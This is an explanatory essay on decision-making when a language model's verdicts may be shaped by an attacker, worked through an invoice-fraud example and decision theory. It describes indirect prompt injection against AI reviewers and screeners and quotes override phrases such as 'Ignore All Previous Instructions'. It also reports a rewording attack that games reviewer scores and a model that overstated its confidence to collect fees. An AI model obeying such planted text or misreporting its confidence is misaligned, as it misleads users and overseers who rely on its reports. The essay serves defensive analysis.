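# Deciding well when some answers come from an oracle that may be adversarial

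## What is the problem, and how does an adversarial answer differ from a mistaken one?

Many decisions depend on answers that the person or program deciding cannot fully check. A court relies on a handwriting expert, and a program that sorts a company's mail relies on a language model to report what each sender wants. Computer scientists loosely call any source of such answers an oracle. Oracles make mistakes, and statisticians have good methods for handling them. The problem is harder when someone who profits from a wrong answer can influence what the oracle reads. Decision theorists, coding theorists and designers of fault-tolerant computers worked on versions of this harder problem decades before anyone used language models to process mail.

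In the modern version, a trusted agent decides and acts but has not read the attacker's text. An oracle reads the text for the agent and returns a verdict, which is an answer that an action depends on, such as yes or no, a category or a score. The agent must decide whether to act on the verdict without reading the text itself, because reading it would expose the agent to the same influence as the oracle.

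### Separating the reader from the actor

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a language model's input to make the model serve the attacker instead of its user. It works because the model receives its task and its material as one string of text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) writes the model's output as F(p‖d), where p is the user's prompt, d is the outside data and ‖ joins the two end to end. Nothing in the joined string prevents d from containing instructions. An injection is direct if the user types the hostile instruction. In the usage that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) follows, it is indirect if the instruction arrives inside a web page, an email or a document, in which case the user may be entirely honest.

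In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Simon Willison (2023) imagined an assistant called Marvin that summarises its owner's mail and receives a message with an instruction to delete everything. He proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and has tools for actions such as sending mail or changing a calendar. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, has no tools and can only return answers. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model directs the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. When the privileged model requests a summary of VAR1, the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as VAR2. The privileged model then directs the controller to display VAR2, without ever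 receiving the text of the email or the summary.

Willison called the arrangement "pretty bad" because it is awkward to build and use, but later work still uses it. In CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a Python program, and a quarantined model handles the untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* builds on that design for systems of several agents.

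Labels don't help when the agent needs to know about the content they stand for, as when it must decide whether to pay a bill. Willison therefore allowed an exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can confirm that the output is one of them and pass it on. Jacob and colleagues extend this exception to numbers and true-or-false values. Answers restricted in this way leave no room for an injected command, but a verdict on the bill fits the same formats, so an attacker can still choose the verdict.

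In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and mails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns true or false. They concede that a malicious file can still trick this model into answering true, but consider this tolerable because the attacker could have got the same result by planting a real invoice. That is reasonable when a false yes only sends the accounts department an irrelevant attachment, but much less reassuring when a yes releases money.

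The same gap appears in the general treatments. The split protects control flow, the sequence of actions the agent takes. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that it does not necessarily protect data flow, because hostile content can still shape what the quarantined model returns. Jacob and colleagues exclude from their threat model inputs that merely mislead the model, reasoning that such inputs leave the assigned task unchanged. Their finding that attacks on their protected agents never succeeded therefore covers hijacked actions but not false verdicts.

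CaMeL tries to close part of the gap by tagging values, so that software can refuse a risky action whose inputs came from an untrusted source. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis with machine-checked proofs, finds that tags which follow data but not control flow are insufficient for some plans, and gives a branching plan as a counterexample. For example, a plan might make a payment if an untrusted answer is yes and send the payment for review if it is no. The payment order need not contain the answer, so the amount and account number can both carry clean tags even though the untrusted answer determined whether the payment was made.

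### Attacks on verdicts

The clearest public cases come from academic peer review. In 2025, reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as "give a positive review only", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The authors were counting on human reviewers to paste the manuscript into a chatbot and copy out its opinion. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) distinguishes such attacks, which aim to change a decision, from the better-known ones that try to make a model produce toxic text.

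A prompt of this kind has since appeared in a published article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, which Taylor & Francis retracted in November 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) and Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). The authors confirmed that they had inserted it in a revised version, and it was in the data-availability statement in white, one-point type, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Retraction Watch also describes a preprint in which the research sleuth Nick Brown found a similar instruction by searching the file for the word "Ignore". The instruction was inside a figure, coloured to match the graph.

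A planted prompt does not establish that any decision changed. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that such text works outside the laboratory. The organisers of the machine-learning conference ICML hid an instruction in every submitted PDF telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They identified 795 reviews as model-written this way, all by people who had agreed not to use a model. In trials before the deadline, most leading models complied more than 80% of the time. But including two harmless phrases is a smaller change than praising a weak paper, so that figure is little evidence of how often hidden text would change a verdict.

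For verdicts, the results vary widely by model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review 898 conference papers with and without an instruction that a doctored font hid from human readers. Of the papers Gemini 3 Flash had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised about 71% to 8 or more. For GPT-5.4, the share was under 2%. The test used one blunt, fixed command ("Ignore All Previous Instructions"), so a subtler attack might still sway GPT-5.4.

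Attackers already hide text in documents that AI models read. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real resumes and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. More than 90% of those injections contained no instruction. Instead, applicants had added invisible skill lists or invented experience, which a screening model would take for facts about the candidate. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports a cruder attempt, in which a hidden passage in a court document asked any AI that read it to take the filer's side.

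### Why chance and malice call for different remedies

Random errors don't depend on what is at stake. A model that misreads smudged digits is as likely to misread one on a €60 bill as on a €6,000 bill, and its reading may be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, asking repeatedly also helps. When an oracle is wrong one time in ten, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

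Adversarial errors occur where they benefit the attacker. An accuracy of 95% is an average over a set of test cases, but an attacker deliberately looks for inputs the oracle gets wrong and sends those, instead of sampling from that set. Willison made a related point against letting software approve low-risk actions by itself: attacks exploit this kind of "statistical edge-case". An attacker who finds a text that works can send it again, to the same oracle or to many others.

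Asking again doesn't help much either, because the error comes from the text, which stays the same. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) repeated each test condition 30 times. Without the hidden sentence, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave their manuscripts a mean score of 2.50 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.50. With it, the mean was 5.00 and the standard deviation was zero. Thirty reviews with the hidden sentence gave no more information than one, but their agreement made them look more trustworthy than the reviews without it. The three models tested were small and already dated, but the mechanism does not depend on size.

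Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, got a similar effect without hiding anything. Formally, the attacker looks for a rewording x′ of a paper x that maximizes the AI reviewer's score f(x′) while keeping the score V(x′) that competent humans would give within a small tolerance of V(x). In practice they reworded only the abstract. In each of five rounds, a program wrote four versions, collected six AI reviews of each, and kept the version with the best average score if it beat the current one. This took about five minutes and cost about one dollar per paper. Repeating the reviews, which an honest user would do to reduce noise, helped the attacker find out which wording really moved the score.

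The rewording raised ratings by a statistically significant amount in about 38% of the rejected conference papers tested. That figure is somewhat generous because it counts the best of three rewording strategies, and three tests at the 5% level could produce a success by chance in up to one paper in seven. Two other results are harder to attribute to chance. The success rate was above 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected and below 30% for borderline ones, the reverse of what one would expect from noise around a threshold. Under two of the strategies, repeated ratings of the same paper also became more alike, so an editor who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted the manipulated reviews more.

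### How many answers the attacker controls

An attacker may control one answer, a limited share of the answers, or every answer derived from one text. A defence that works in one of these cases can be useless in another.

An adversary may control only one answer, as in the folder of invoices that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. Each file goes to a separate model that receives nothing else, so a hostile file can corrupt only the answer about itself. The damage is limited to what that answer can trigger.

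An attacker controls a limited share of the answers when the agent draws on many sources and the attacker has reached only some of them. Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent in which the quarantined model turns each customer review into two integers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. Someone who posts three false reviews among forty controls three pairs of numbers. The other thirty-seven pairs may outweigh them, depending on how the agent combines the scores and how easily the attacker can post more reviews.

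People most often mistake several answers for safety in numbers when all of them derive from one text. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, gave 180 medical manuscripts to four models from four companies. On the clean manuscripts, most pairs of models agreed barely more than chance would produce, which is what one wants from independent judges. The researchers then hid a line in white type that argued against whatever each model had first recommended. Recommendations changed in 608 of 720 cases. A warning in the prompt to disregard such lines reduced the number only to 553, and DeepSeek-V3, which pointed out the hidden text in 61% of manuscripts when warned, still changed its recommendation in 99% of them.

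The tests took place in the summer of 2025, on models that have since been replaced by newer ones. No model reviewed a clean manuscript twice, so some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between reviews. In 643 of the 720 cases, the line pushed an acceptance towards rejection, so the experiment is mostly about sabotaging other people's papers. Even so, it shows that the four models shared a weakness although their honest reviews differed, and a panel protects against an attacker only if its members have different weaknesses.

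### An invoice arrives by email

Suppose a company's accounts agent receives invoices by email and asks a quarantined model whether each one is genuine. If the answer is yes, the agent pays the invoice automatically, and if it is no, the agent sends the invoice to a member of staff. The agent can also ignore the model and send every invoice to staff, which is the baseline for measuring gains and losses.

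| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | staff time saved by paying a genuine invoice automatically | €15 |
| L | net loss from paying a forged invoice | €6,000 |
| π | share of incoming invoices that are forged | varies |
| s | probability that a forged invoice gets a yes | varies |
| t | probability that a genuine invoice gets a yes | 0.95 |

The model's random errors on honest mail are reflected in t. One genuine invoice in twenty goes to a person unnecessarily, and the company forgoes €15. The effect of the attacker's work is reflected in s, which covers both clumsy forgeries that slip through by accident and forgeries whose wording somebody has tuned against a similar model. Tests on last year's mail can't establish the value of s for next year's. The example fits all three cases of control. A forger with one invoice controls one answer. If the agent also consults the supplier's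 order records and the bank's register of account holders, a forger who has tampered with one of these controls a share of the answers. If the agent gives the same PDF to three different models, every answer comes from the forger's text.

We assume that manual review is always correct. This makes caution look better than it is, because people who approve things all day stop paying attention. Willison expected users to click "OK" as fast as they could, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

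## When is an answer worth acting on, and what if the attacker adapts?

When the quarantined model answers yes, the accounts agent can pay the invoice or send it to staff anyway. Let q be the probability that an invoice with a yes is a forgery. Paying saves €15 with probability 1 − q and loses €6,000 with probability q, so it beats manual review when (1 − q)b > qL, which rearranges to

q < b / (b + L).

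Here the right-hand side is 15/6,015, or about 0.25%. The agent should pay only if fewer than about one in 400 of the invoices that get a yes are forgeries. This threshold depends only on the stakes, so it doesn't change with the model's accuracy.

Whether a particular model meets the threshold depends on π, s and t. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use here in terms of odds: the odds of forgery after a yes equal the odds beforehand multiplied by s/t. Suppose 1% of incoming invoices are forgeries and 3% of forgeries get a yes. The odds start at 1 to 99, a yes multiplies them by 0.03/0.95, and q comes out at about 0.03%, well under the threshold. Averaged over all incoming mail, the gain from paying on a yes is

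G = (1 − π)tb − πsL = €14.11 − €1.80 = €12.31 per invoice.

If forgers improve and s rises, G shrinks, reaching zero at s ≈ 23.5%. Above that, the company would do better to switch the model off.

The company could hardly detect this from overall accuracy. The model classifies 95.0% of all invoices correctly at s = 3% and about 94.6% at s = 50%, because nearly all invoices are genuine. But at s = 50% the company loses €15.89 per invoice instead of gaining €12.31. Mistakes on genuine invoices matter much less. If t fell from 95% to 80%, the company's gain would fall by only about €2.23.

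### Can a free answer do harm?

An agent that distrusts the model can ignore its answer, so it seems that a free answer can never leave the agent worse off. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this claim in 1967, and Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea in the 1920s. In a related result from 1953, David Blackwell proved that if one source is equivalent to another with noise added, no decision-maker can do better with the noisier one.

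Good's proof compares two orders of doing things. For each answer k and action j, let g(k, j) be the probability of the answer multiplied by the expected payoff of the action given that answer. An agent that decides without asking must pick one action for all answers, and gets max_j Σ_k g(k, j). An agent that asks first can pick the best action for each answer, and gets Σ_k max_j g(k, j). The second quantity is never smaller, because the agent that asks can always choose the same action whatever the answer. For the invoices, with π = 1% and s = 3%, the figures are:

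| | Pay | Send to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | +€12.31 | €0 |
| Model answers no | −€57.46 | €0 |
| Total, if the agent decides without asking | −€45.15 | €0 |

Without the model, the company's best option is to send every invoice to staff. With it, the company pays the invoices in the top row, sends those in the second row to staff, and gains €12.31. If s were 50%, the top-left entry would be −€15.89. An agent that knew this would send both kinds of invoice to staff, so the model would add no value but do no harm.

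The words "an agent that knew this" matter a great deal. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, point out that Good's theorem does not promise that looking will turn out well. It promises only that looking is better in expectation, by the agent's own beliefs beforehand. An agent that believes s is 3% when it is really 50% expects to gain €12.31 per invoice and in fact loses €15.89. Nothing in the proof protects it, since the proof takes the agent's beliefs about the source as given. (If the agent has only a range of values for s, even the theorem becomes doubtful. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) deals with decision rules under which such an agent may, or even must, turn free evidence down.)

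The theorem also assumes that the agent will handle the answer properly. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner should refuse the experiment, even if it is free. A language model about to read a hostile email is in much the same position. Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds if the agent now endorses the beliefs it will end up with, even if it learns no fact for certain. This means that if the agent learned it was going to assign probability p to some claim, it would assign p to that claim today. An agent that expects to find the email convincing whether or not the invoice is genuine fails this test, so it is right to let something else read the email.

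The agent must also be right about what it has learned. When the model answers yes, the agent learns only that the model said yes, not that the invoice is genuine. Ahmed and Salow mention taking signals at face value as one known way for the theorem to fail, and add a stranger one of their own. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance lets you see its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so you would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on an even number, and you would lose. If the hand were on an even number, you would bet on odd and lose in the same way, so you know in advance that you will lose 60 cents if you look.

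The trick works because you can't tell exactly which evidence you received. If you could, you would work out that only a hand at 53 produces it. Some philosophers deny that evidence works this way, but the example gives another reason to restrict the quarantined model to a fixed set of answers, since software can always tell a yes from a no.

Seeing an answer can also leave you worse off, even if you are free to ignore it. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example in which a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would pick if left to yourself, and puts a dollar in that one. A bystander who saw this hands you a note naming the box, which you consider 90% reliable. If you leave the note unread, you get the dollar. If you read it, you will want to follow it, and your expected winnings fall to 90 cents. The argument assumes causal decision theory, which judges an act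 by what it would bring about. Software can discard a verdict completely, but an employee who sees "verified" beside an invoice may read the invoice less carefully, which would weaken the manual review the company falls back on.

### Forgers notice what the company does

Good's proof also assumes that asking about something doesn't change it. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, proves that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Asking the model about an invoice doesn't change that invoice, but if a company is known to pay whenever the model answers yes, attackers will send it different invoices next month.

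Under the old arrangement, in which staff check everything and never err, a forger can't win. Suppose that each attempt costs €20, covering a plausible supplier name, a bank account and some time, and that a successful forger collects the full €6,000. Once the company pays on a yes and 3% of forgeries get one, an attempt brings in €180 on average. That is nine times its cost, and forgers will send more. At s = 3% the policy breaks even when

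(1 − π) × €14.25 = π × €180,

which gives π ≈ 7.3%. A company with 1,000 genuine invoices a month reaches that point at about 79 forged ones, which cost their senders less than €1,600 in all. The 1% in the original calculation was therefore never a fixed fact about the world. If the company measured it while staff were checking everything, it measured how many people forge invoices when forging doesn't pay.

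A better-informed party can lose in this way even if its information is perfect. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) constructs a small game between a defender and an attacker. The world is in one of two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses L or R. Each cell of the table lists the defender's payoff first.

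| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

An uninformed defender declines, since an even chance of −10 is too dangerous. The attacker expects this and plays R, so the defender gets 3. Now suppose the defender has an honest AI adviser that knows the state and tells only the defender. The defender then guesses, because guessing correctly beats declining in both columns. The attacker knows about the adviser and switches to L, so the defender gets 2, a third less than it got without the advice.

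In the game above, the harm comes from the attacker's knowledge of the adviser, not from the information itself. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that examples like this compare equilibria of two different games, because one player's information and what the others know about it change together. If both situations are parts of one larger game, and only the one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium. A defender with a secret adviser, for example, would guess correctly while the attacker still played R, and would get 4. But a company can't rely on such secrecy if forgers can find out how it treats invoices by sending some.

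### Deterrence, and who moves first

The company can choose a rule that makes forging unprofitable instead of waiting for forgers to respond. Suppose it pays automatically on only a random fraction r of the yes answers and sends the rest to staff. An attempt then earns the forger s × r × €6,000 on average. If s is 3%, r can be at most about 11% to keep this at or below the €20 cost. Alternatively, the company can pay on every yes, up to a maximum of C. The forger then earns at most s × C on average, so C can be at most about €666.

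The cap is usually better than random selection. With no forgeries left, random selection at 11% gains the company about €1.58 per invoice, compared with €14.25 if it could safely pay on every yes. A €666 cap gains the full saving on each genuine invoice at or below that amount, so it beats random selection if more than one in nine genuine invoices qualifies. Splitting one large forgery into ten small ones does not get around the cap, as long as each attempt costs another €20.

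That €20 is the weak point. The attack on AI reviewers that reworded abstracts cost about a dollar per paper, and a forger who has paid for one good template can reuse it. Tuning the text also raises s. Both rules depend on the ratio of the two numbers, and become strict very quickly:

| Cost of an attempt | Share of forgeries that get a yes | Largest share the agent can pay automatically | Or: highest automatic payment |
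|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 3% | 11% | €666 |
| €20 | 30% | 1.1% | €66 |
| €1 | 3% | 0.6% | €33 |
| €1 | 30% | 0.06% | €3 |

Punishment has the opposite effect. If every failed attempt cost the forger a further €100 on average, the company could pay automatically on about 66% of yes answers instead of 11%. But someone would have to find the forger, which is hard when the company has only an email.

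Now suppose the company doesn't commit to a rule and does whatever seems best given the forgeries it expects. When forgeries are rare, it pays on every yes, which attracts forgers until it stops paying and they leave. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which the company pays on 11% of yes answers and forgeries make up 7.3% of the mail. At that level of forgery, paying on a yes and sending the invoice to staff are equally good, so the company gains nothing from having the model. It would gain nothing from a better model either. If s fell to 1%, the company would pay more often and forgers would send more invoices, until forgeries made up 19% of the mail.

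A company that commits in advance to paying on just under 11% of yes answers behaves almost exactly as it does in that mixture. But forgers who know the rule won't change have no reason to try, so the company keeps its €1.58. Commitment also lets the company benefit from a better model. At s = 1%, it could pay on a third of yes answers and gain €4.75.

Game theorists know this pattern from inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to catch somebody breaking a rule, as in arms control or tax audits. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat an inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it as a natural case of what economists call leadership. In the repeated inspections that von Stengel (2016) analyses in *Recursive inspection games*, an inspector who commits uses the same random schedule as one who does not, but commitment leads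 the other party to act legally as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes cheating. More generally, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the equilibria of the game without commitment.

The attacker can also benefit from moving first. A single forger who controlled all the forgeries could hold them just below 7.3% of the mail, so that paying on every yes remained barely worthwhile for the company. The forger would then make a profit of about €160 per attempt. Competing forgers can't do this, because each has a reason to send one more. So a company that sees a low and steady rate of fraud cannot tell from that alone whether it has deterred its attackers or is paying one who limits the number of forgeries.

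Committing to the rule is hard because, once the forgeries stop, sending eight of every nine yes answers to staff looks like waste. A manager who reviews the figures will want to relax the rule, which brings the forgers back. It helps to write the rule into software that nobody can adjust from day to day, and to tell people about it, since a secret rule deters no one. A cap has another advantage here, because a forger can understand "we never pay more than €666 without a person checking" at once, but needs many attempts to discover that a random rule accepts one yes in nine without a check.

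*The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders who can commit only partly, by promising that their action will fall within some set. If the available sets are intervals that do not overlap, the leader's result lies between those of full commitment and no commitment. With other collections of sets, the leader can do worse than with no power to commit.

### Why a forger's own words prove nothing

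So far we have taken the value of s as given. To explain where it comes from, we need to know what a sender who wants a yes can credibly tell a receiver who wants the truth. Economists call a message cheap talk if it can't be verified and sending it doesn't itself change anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the starting point for studying it. In the paper's model, the sender knows a quantity that the receiver doesn't, and the two want somewhat different actions for each value of it. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the quantity.

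Suppose a garage knows how badly a car is damaged and the owner doesn't. The damage x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The owner wants to spend exactly x on repairs, the garage wants the owner to spend x + d, and each one's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual and preferred amounts. If the garage named a number, it would name one that was too high, and the owner would discount it. But the garage can credibly say "minor" or "serious". With d = 0.1, it says "minor" when x is below 0.3 and "serious" otherwise. The owner then spends the average for the range, which is 0.15 for minor damage and 0.65 for serious damage. When x is exactly 0.3, the garage wants the owner to spend 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts, so it has no reason to prefer either word. In general the dividing line is 1/2 − 2d. When d reaches 1/4, the "minor" range vanishes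 and the garage's answer carries no information.

Crawford and Sobel show that closer preferences allow more informative messages. A forger is at the opposite extreme, because it wants payment whatever the truth is. If one form of words made payment more likely than another, every forger would use it. Genuine suppliers also want payment, so the two groups end up sending the same text. In terms of the invoice example, any feature of the text that a forger can copy for nothing will sooner or later appear as often in forgeries as in genuine invoices. That pushes s/t towards 1, at which point a yes leaves the odds of forgery where they were. At π = 1% that is four times the threshold, and the agent should not pay. A model that judges only the text is useful for as long as forgers are careless or copying is expensive. (Opposed interests don't rule out all honest communication. A shop assistant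 who earns the same commission on either of two coats has no reason to lie about which one fits.)

A receiver can give messages more weight if the sender loses something by lying or if the messages can be verified. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) contrasts cheap talk with an older line of theory, in which senders can withhold information but not falsify it. Silence then becomes informative, which can hurt the party with something to hide. Mattsson and colleagues give an example in which half of all defenders are strong and half weak, and an AI adviser can publicly prove which kind a defender is. Without the adviser, an attacker who can't tell them apart launches a minor attack, and every defender gets a payoff of 2. With it, strong defenders prove their strength and get 3. The attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which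 leaves weak defenders with −10 and lowers the average to −3.5. An adviser that could commit to saying nothing would have prevented this, but once it has seen a strong defender, it has an incentive to reveal that strength.

Even without an attacker, the oracle itself may have an interest in the answer. In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), an AI agent reports how confident it is about a task, and the user either pays it a fee c to try or does the job herself at a higher cost e. If success is worth r, she should delegate when the chance of success exceeds 1 − (e − c)/r, the same kind of threshold as for invoices. The agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds. *The Confidence Game* proves that honest reporting is never an equilibrium, even if the agent has a reputation to protect. If users believed its reports, they would attribute a failure after a confident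 report to bad luck, so the agent could safely exaggerate.

They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By their calculation, this behaviour loses the user 68% of what they could have gained from delegating. Most of that loss (71%) comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so even a user who understood the incentives perfectly could recover only the rest. Similarly, knowing the true value of s stops the agent from being fooled but doesn't make the answers more informative.

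### When the sender can alter the report some of the time

A quarantined model gives its own verdict unless an injection succeeds, in which case it gives the forger's. The closest match in economics is the setup in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022). A sender publicly commissions a report, specifying how its messages will depend on the truth. With probability χ, called credibility, the receiver gets a message from that report. Otherwise, the sender secretly picks the message after seeing the truth. The receiver knows χ but cannot tell whether the message came from the report or was picked by the sender.

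In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The firm therefore makes the large investment if it puts the chance of a good economy at 3/4 or more, invests nothing if it puts it at 1/4 or less, and makes the small investment in between.

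If the bank is fully credible, the leader commissions a deliberately imprecise report that gives good news in 3/4 of good economies and in 1/4 of bad ones. Good news raises the firm's estimate of the probability that the economy is good to 3/4, just enough for a large investment. Bad news lowers it only to 1/4, where a small investment is still acceptable. The firm earns 1/4 on average, the same as with no report.

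If the leader instead controls the message one time in three, so that χ = 2/3, good news from the same blurred report would raise the firm's belief only to 5/8, because the leader always sends good news when able to choose. To be more convincing, the leader does best with a report that is fully truthful whenever nobody interferes. Good news then raises the firm's belief to 1/(2 − χ) = 3/4. Bad news now reliably means a bad economy, so the firm can stay out, and its average profit rises to 1/3. The firm does better under the weaker institution, an effect that Lipnowski and colleagues call productive mistrust. If credibility falls any further, even a fully truthful report can't raise the firm's belief to 3/4. The leader then does best with a report that conveys nothing, and the firm's average profit returns to 1/4.

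| Credibility χ | Average investment (the leader's aim) | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 or more | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The firm's gain is no reason for an accounts department to welcome a slightly corruptible model. The firm gains only because the leader designs the official report and has to make it more honest to keep the firm's trust. A forger does not design the quarantined model, and so can't improve its honest verdicts to make up for the dishonest ones. The effect also requires the firm to have a middle option. Lipnowski and colleagues show that it cannot occur if a fully credible sender's bad news already reveals the truth completely, as it does when there are only two possible truths and two possible actions, such as genuine or forged and pay or don't pay.

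The sudden loss of trust does carry over. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that for some starting beliefs a tiny fall in credibility causes a large drop in the sender's payoff, unless the sender had nothing to gain from persuasion. They also extend the model to credibility that varies with the truth, which suits a case where only forged invoices carry injections. Suppose that an injection succeeds on a share 1 − χ of forged invoices, and that the model lets 3% of the rest through. Then s = (1 − χ) + 0.03χ. With π fixed at 1%, s reaches the break-even value of 23.5% when χ is about 79%. Just above that level, a company that knows χ still pays on every yes, and each forgery earns about €1,400 on average. Just below it, the company stops paying automatically and forgeries earn nothing. The company's own gain falls smoothly to zero as χ drops to that level, so it sees no comparable jump in its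 accounts that would signal when to stop.

Senders who do design their own messages may also respond to better checking by revealing less. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a model of public communication in which easier verification leads the sender to choose a less informative signal. The receivers' checking partly replaces information the sender would otherwise have had to provide.

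## What rule should be used when the chance of corruption is unknown?

The payment threshold is useful only if the company can estimate q, the probability that an invoice with a yes is a forgery, but past mail can't establish what forgers will do next. Econometricians call a quantity partially identified if even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that analysts should state the range and choose a decision rule that works with it, instead of picking one convenient value. He also criticises "wishful extrapolation", which would include assuming that next year's forgers will do no better than last year's.

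Several rules can work with a range, and they give very different instructions for the same invoice.

### Preparing for the worst

Maximin picks the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Sending an invoice to staff always yields €0, while paying it can lose €6,000, so the agent sends every invoice to staff, whatever the model's verdict. A much better model wouldn't change this as long as it might still approve some forgery.

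The statistician Abraham Wald studied the maximin rule (in the equivalent form of minimising the largest loss) because he doubted that people could always specify the probabilities that other methods need. Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that it was "ultrapessimistic", because people who have evidence should not behave as if they knew nothing. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a general version of his point for a planner who has data on a new policy and must choose between it and the status quo. If the new policy is no better in at least one possible state of the world, ignoring the data and keeping the status quo is optimal under maximin.

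Maximin is less absurd than it sounds in the invoice example, because the company really does have an opponent and has a tolerable fallback. It becomes much less useful when there is no safe option. Suppose the agent has to send a payment to one of two bank accounts, and both may belong to forgers. Both choices have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no guidance until the agent learns something that rules out part of the danger. Whoever controls that information can then control which account the agent pays.

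Rosenthal (2025), in *Identification Design*, studies how a source that never lies can steer a decision-maker by choosing what to disclose. In his example, a policymaker wants to know whether a treatment helps. The full data show an average outcome of 0.25 without treatment and 0.125 with it, so the policymaker should not treat. If the researcher hides which of two groups each patient belonged to, a policymaker who uses maximin judges each option by its worst case, which is that the patients who got it were the ones it suited best. The averages could then be as low as 0.05 without treatment and 0.10 with it, so the policymaker chooses treatment. Rosenthal proves that a source can steer such a decision-maker to any action, whatever the truth, exactly when all actions have the same worst payoff. Knowing what the source wants doesn't help the decision-maker.

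The staff check protects the company from this. Paying beats a guaranteed €0 only if it is profitable in every case consistent with what the agent has been told. If the source is selective but truthful, the true case is one of these, so the source can make the agent too cautious but can't make it pay at a loss. A forger could, because false information may rule out the true case.

### Comparing with hindsight

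Savage's own proposal was minimax regret, where regret is the shortfall from what would have been best in hindsight. For one invoice, the regrets are:

| | Invoice is genuine | Invoice is forged |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | €0 | €6,000 |
| Send to staff | €15 | €0 |

If the agent pays with probability p, its expected regret is €15 × (1 − p) on a genuine invoice and €6,000 × p on a forged one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives p = 15/6,015, or about 0.25%, so the agent pays one invoice in 401 at random. The threshold for q is the same number, because both come from equating a multiple of €15 with a multiple of €6,000. Paying at random lowers the largest expected regret only slightly, from €15 if staff check everything to €14.96.

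An agent using minimax regret also ignores the verdict in this extreme case. Suppose it paid more often after a yes than after a no. A forger who could obtain either answer would aim for the yes, so the regret on forgeries would depend only on the higher rate. Raising the lower rate to match would not increase the worst-case regret on forgeries, and staff would have fewer genuine invoices to check. The agent therefore does best to pay one invoice in 401, whatever the model answers.

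The verdict begins to matter once the company can exclude something. Suppose it is sure that, among invoices with a yes, the share of forgeries is at most q_max. The regret from not paying is largest when there are no forgeries, and the regret from paying is largest when q = q_max. Setting

(1 − p) × 15 = p × (6,015 × q_max − 15)

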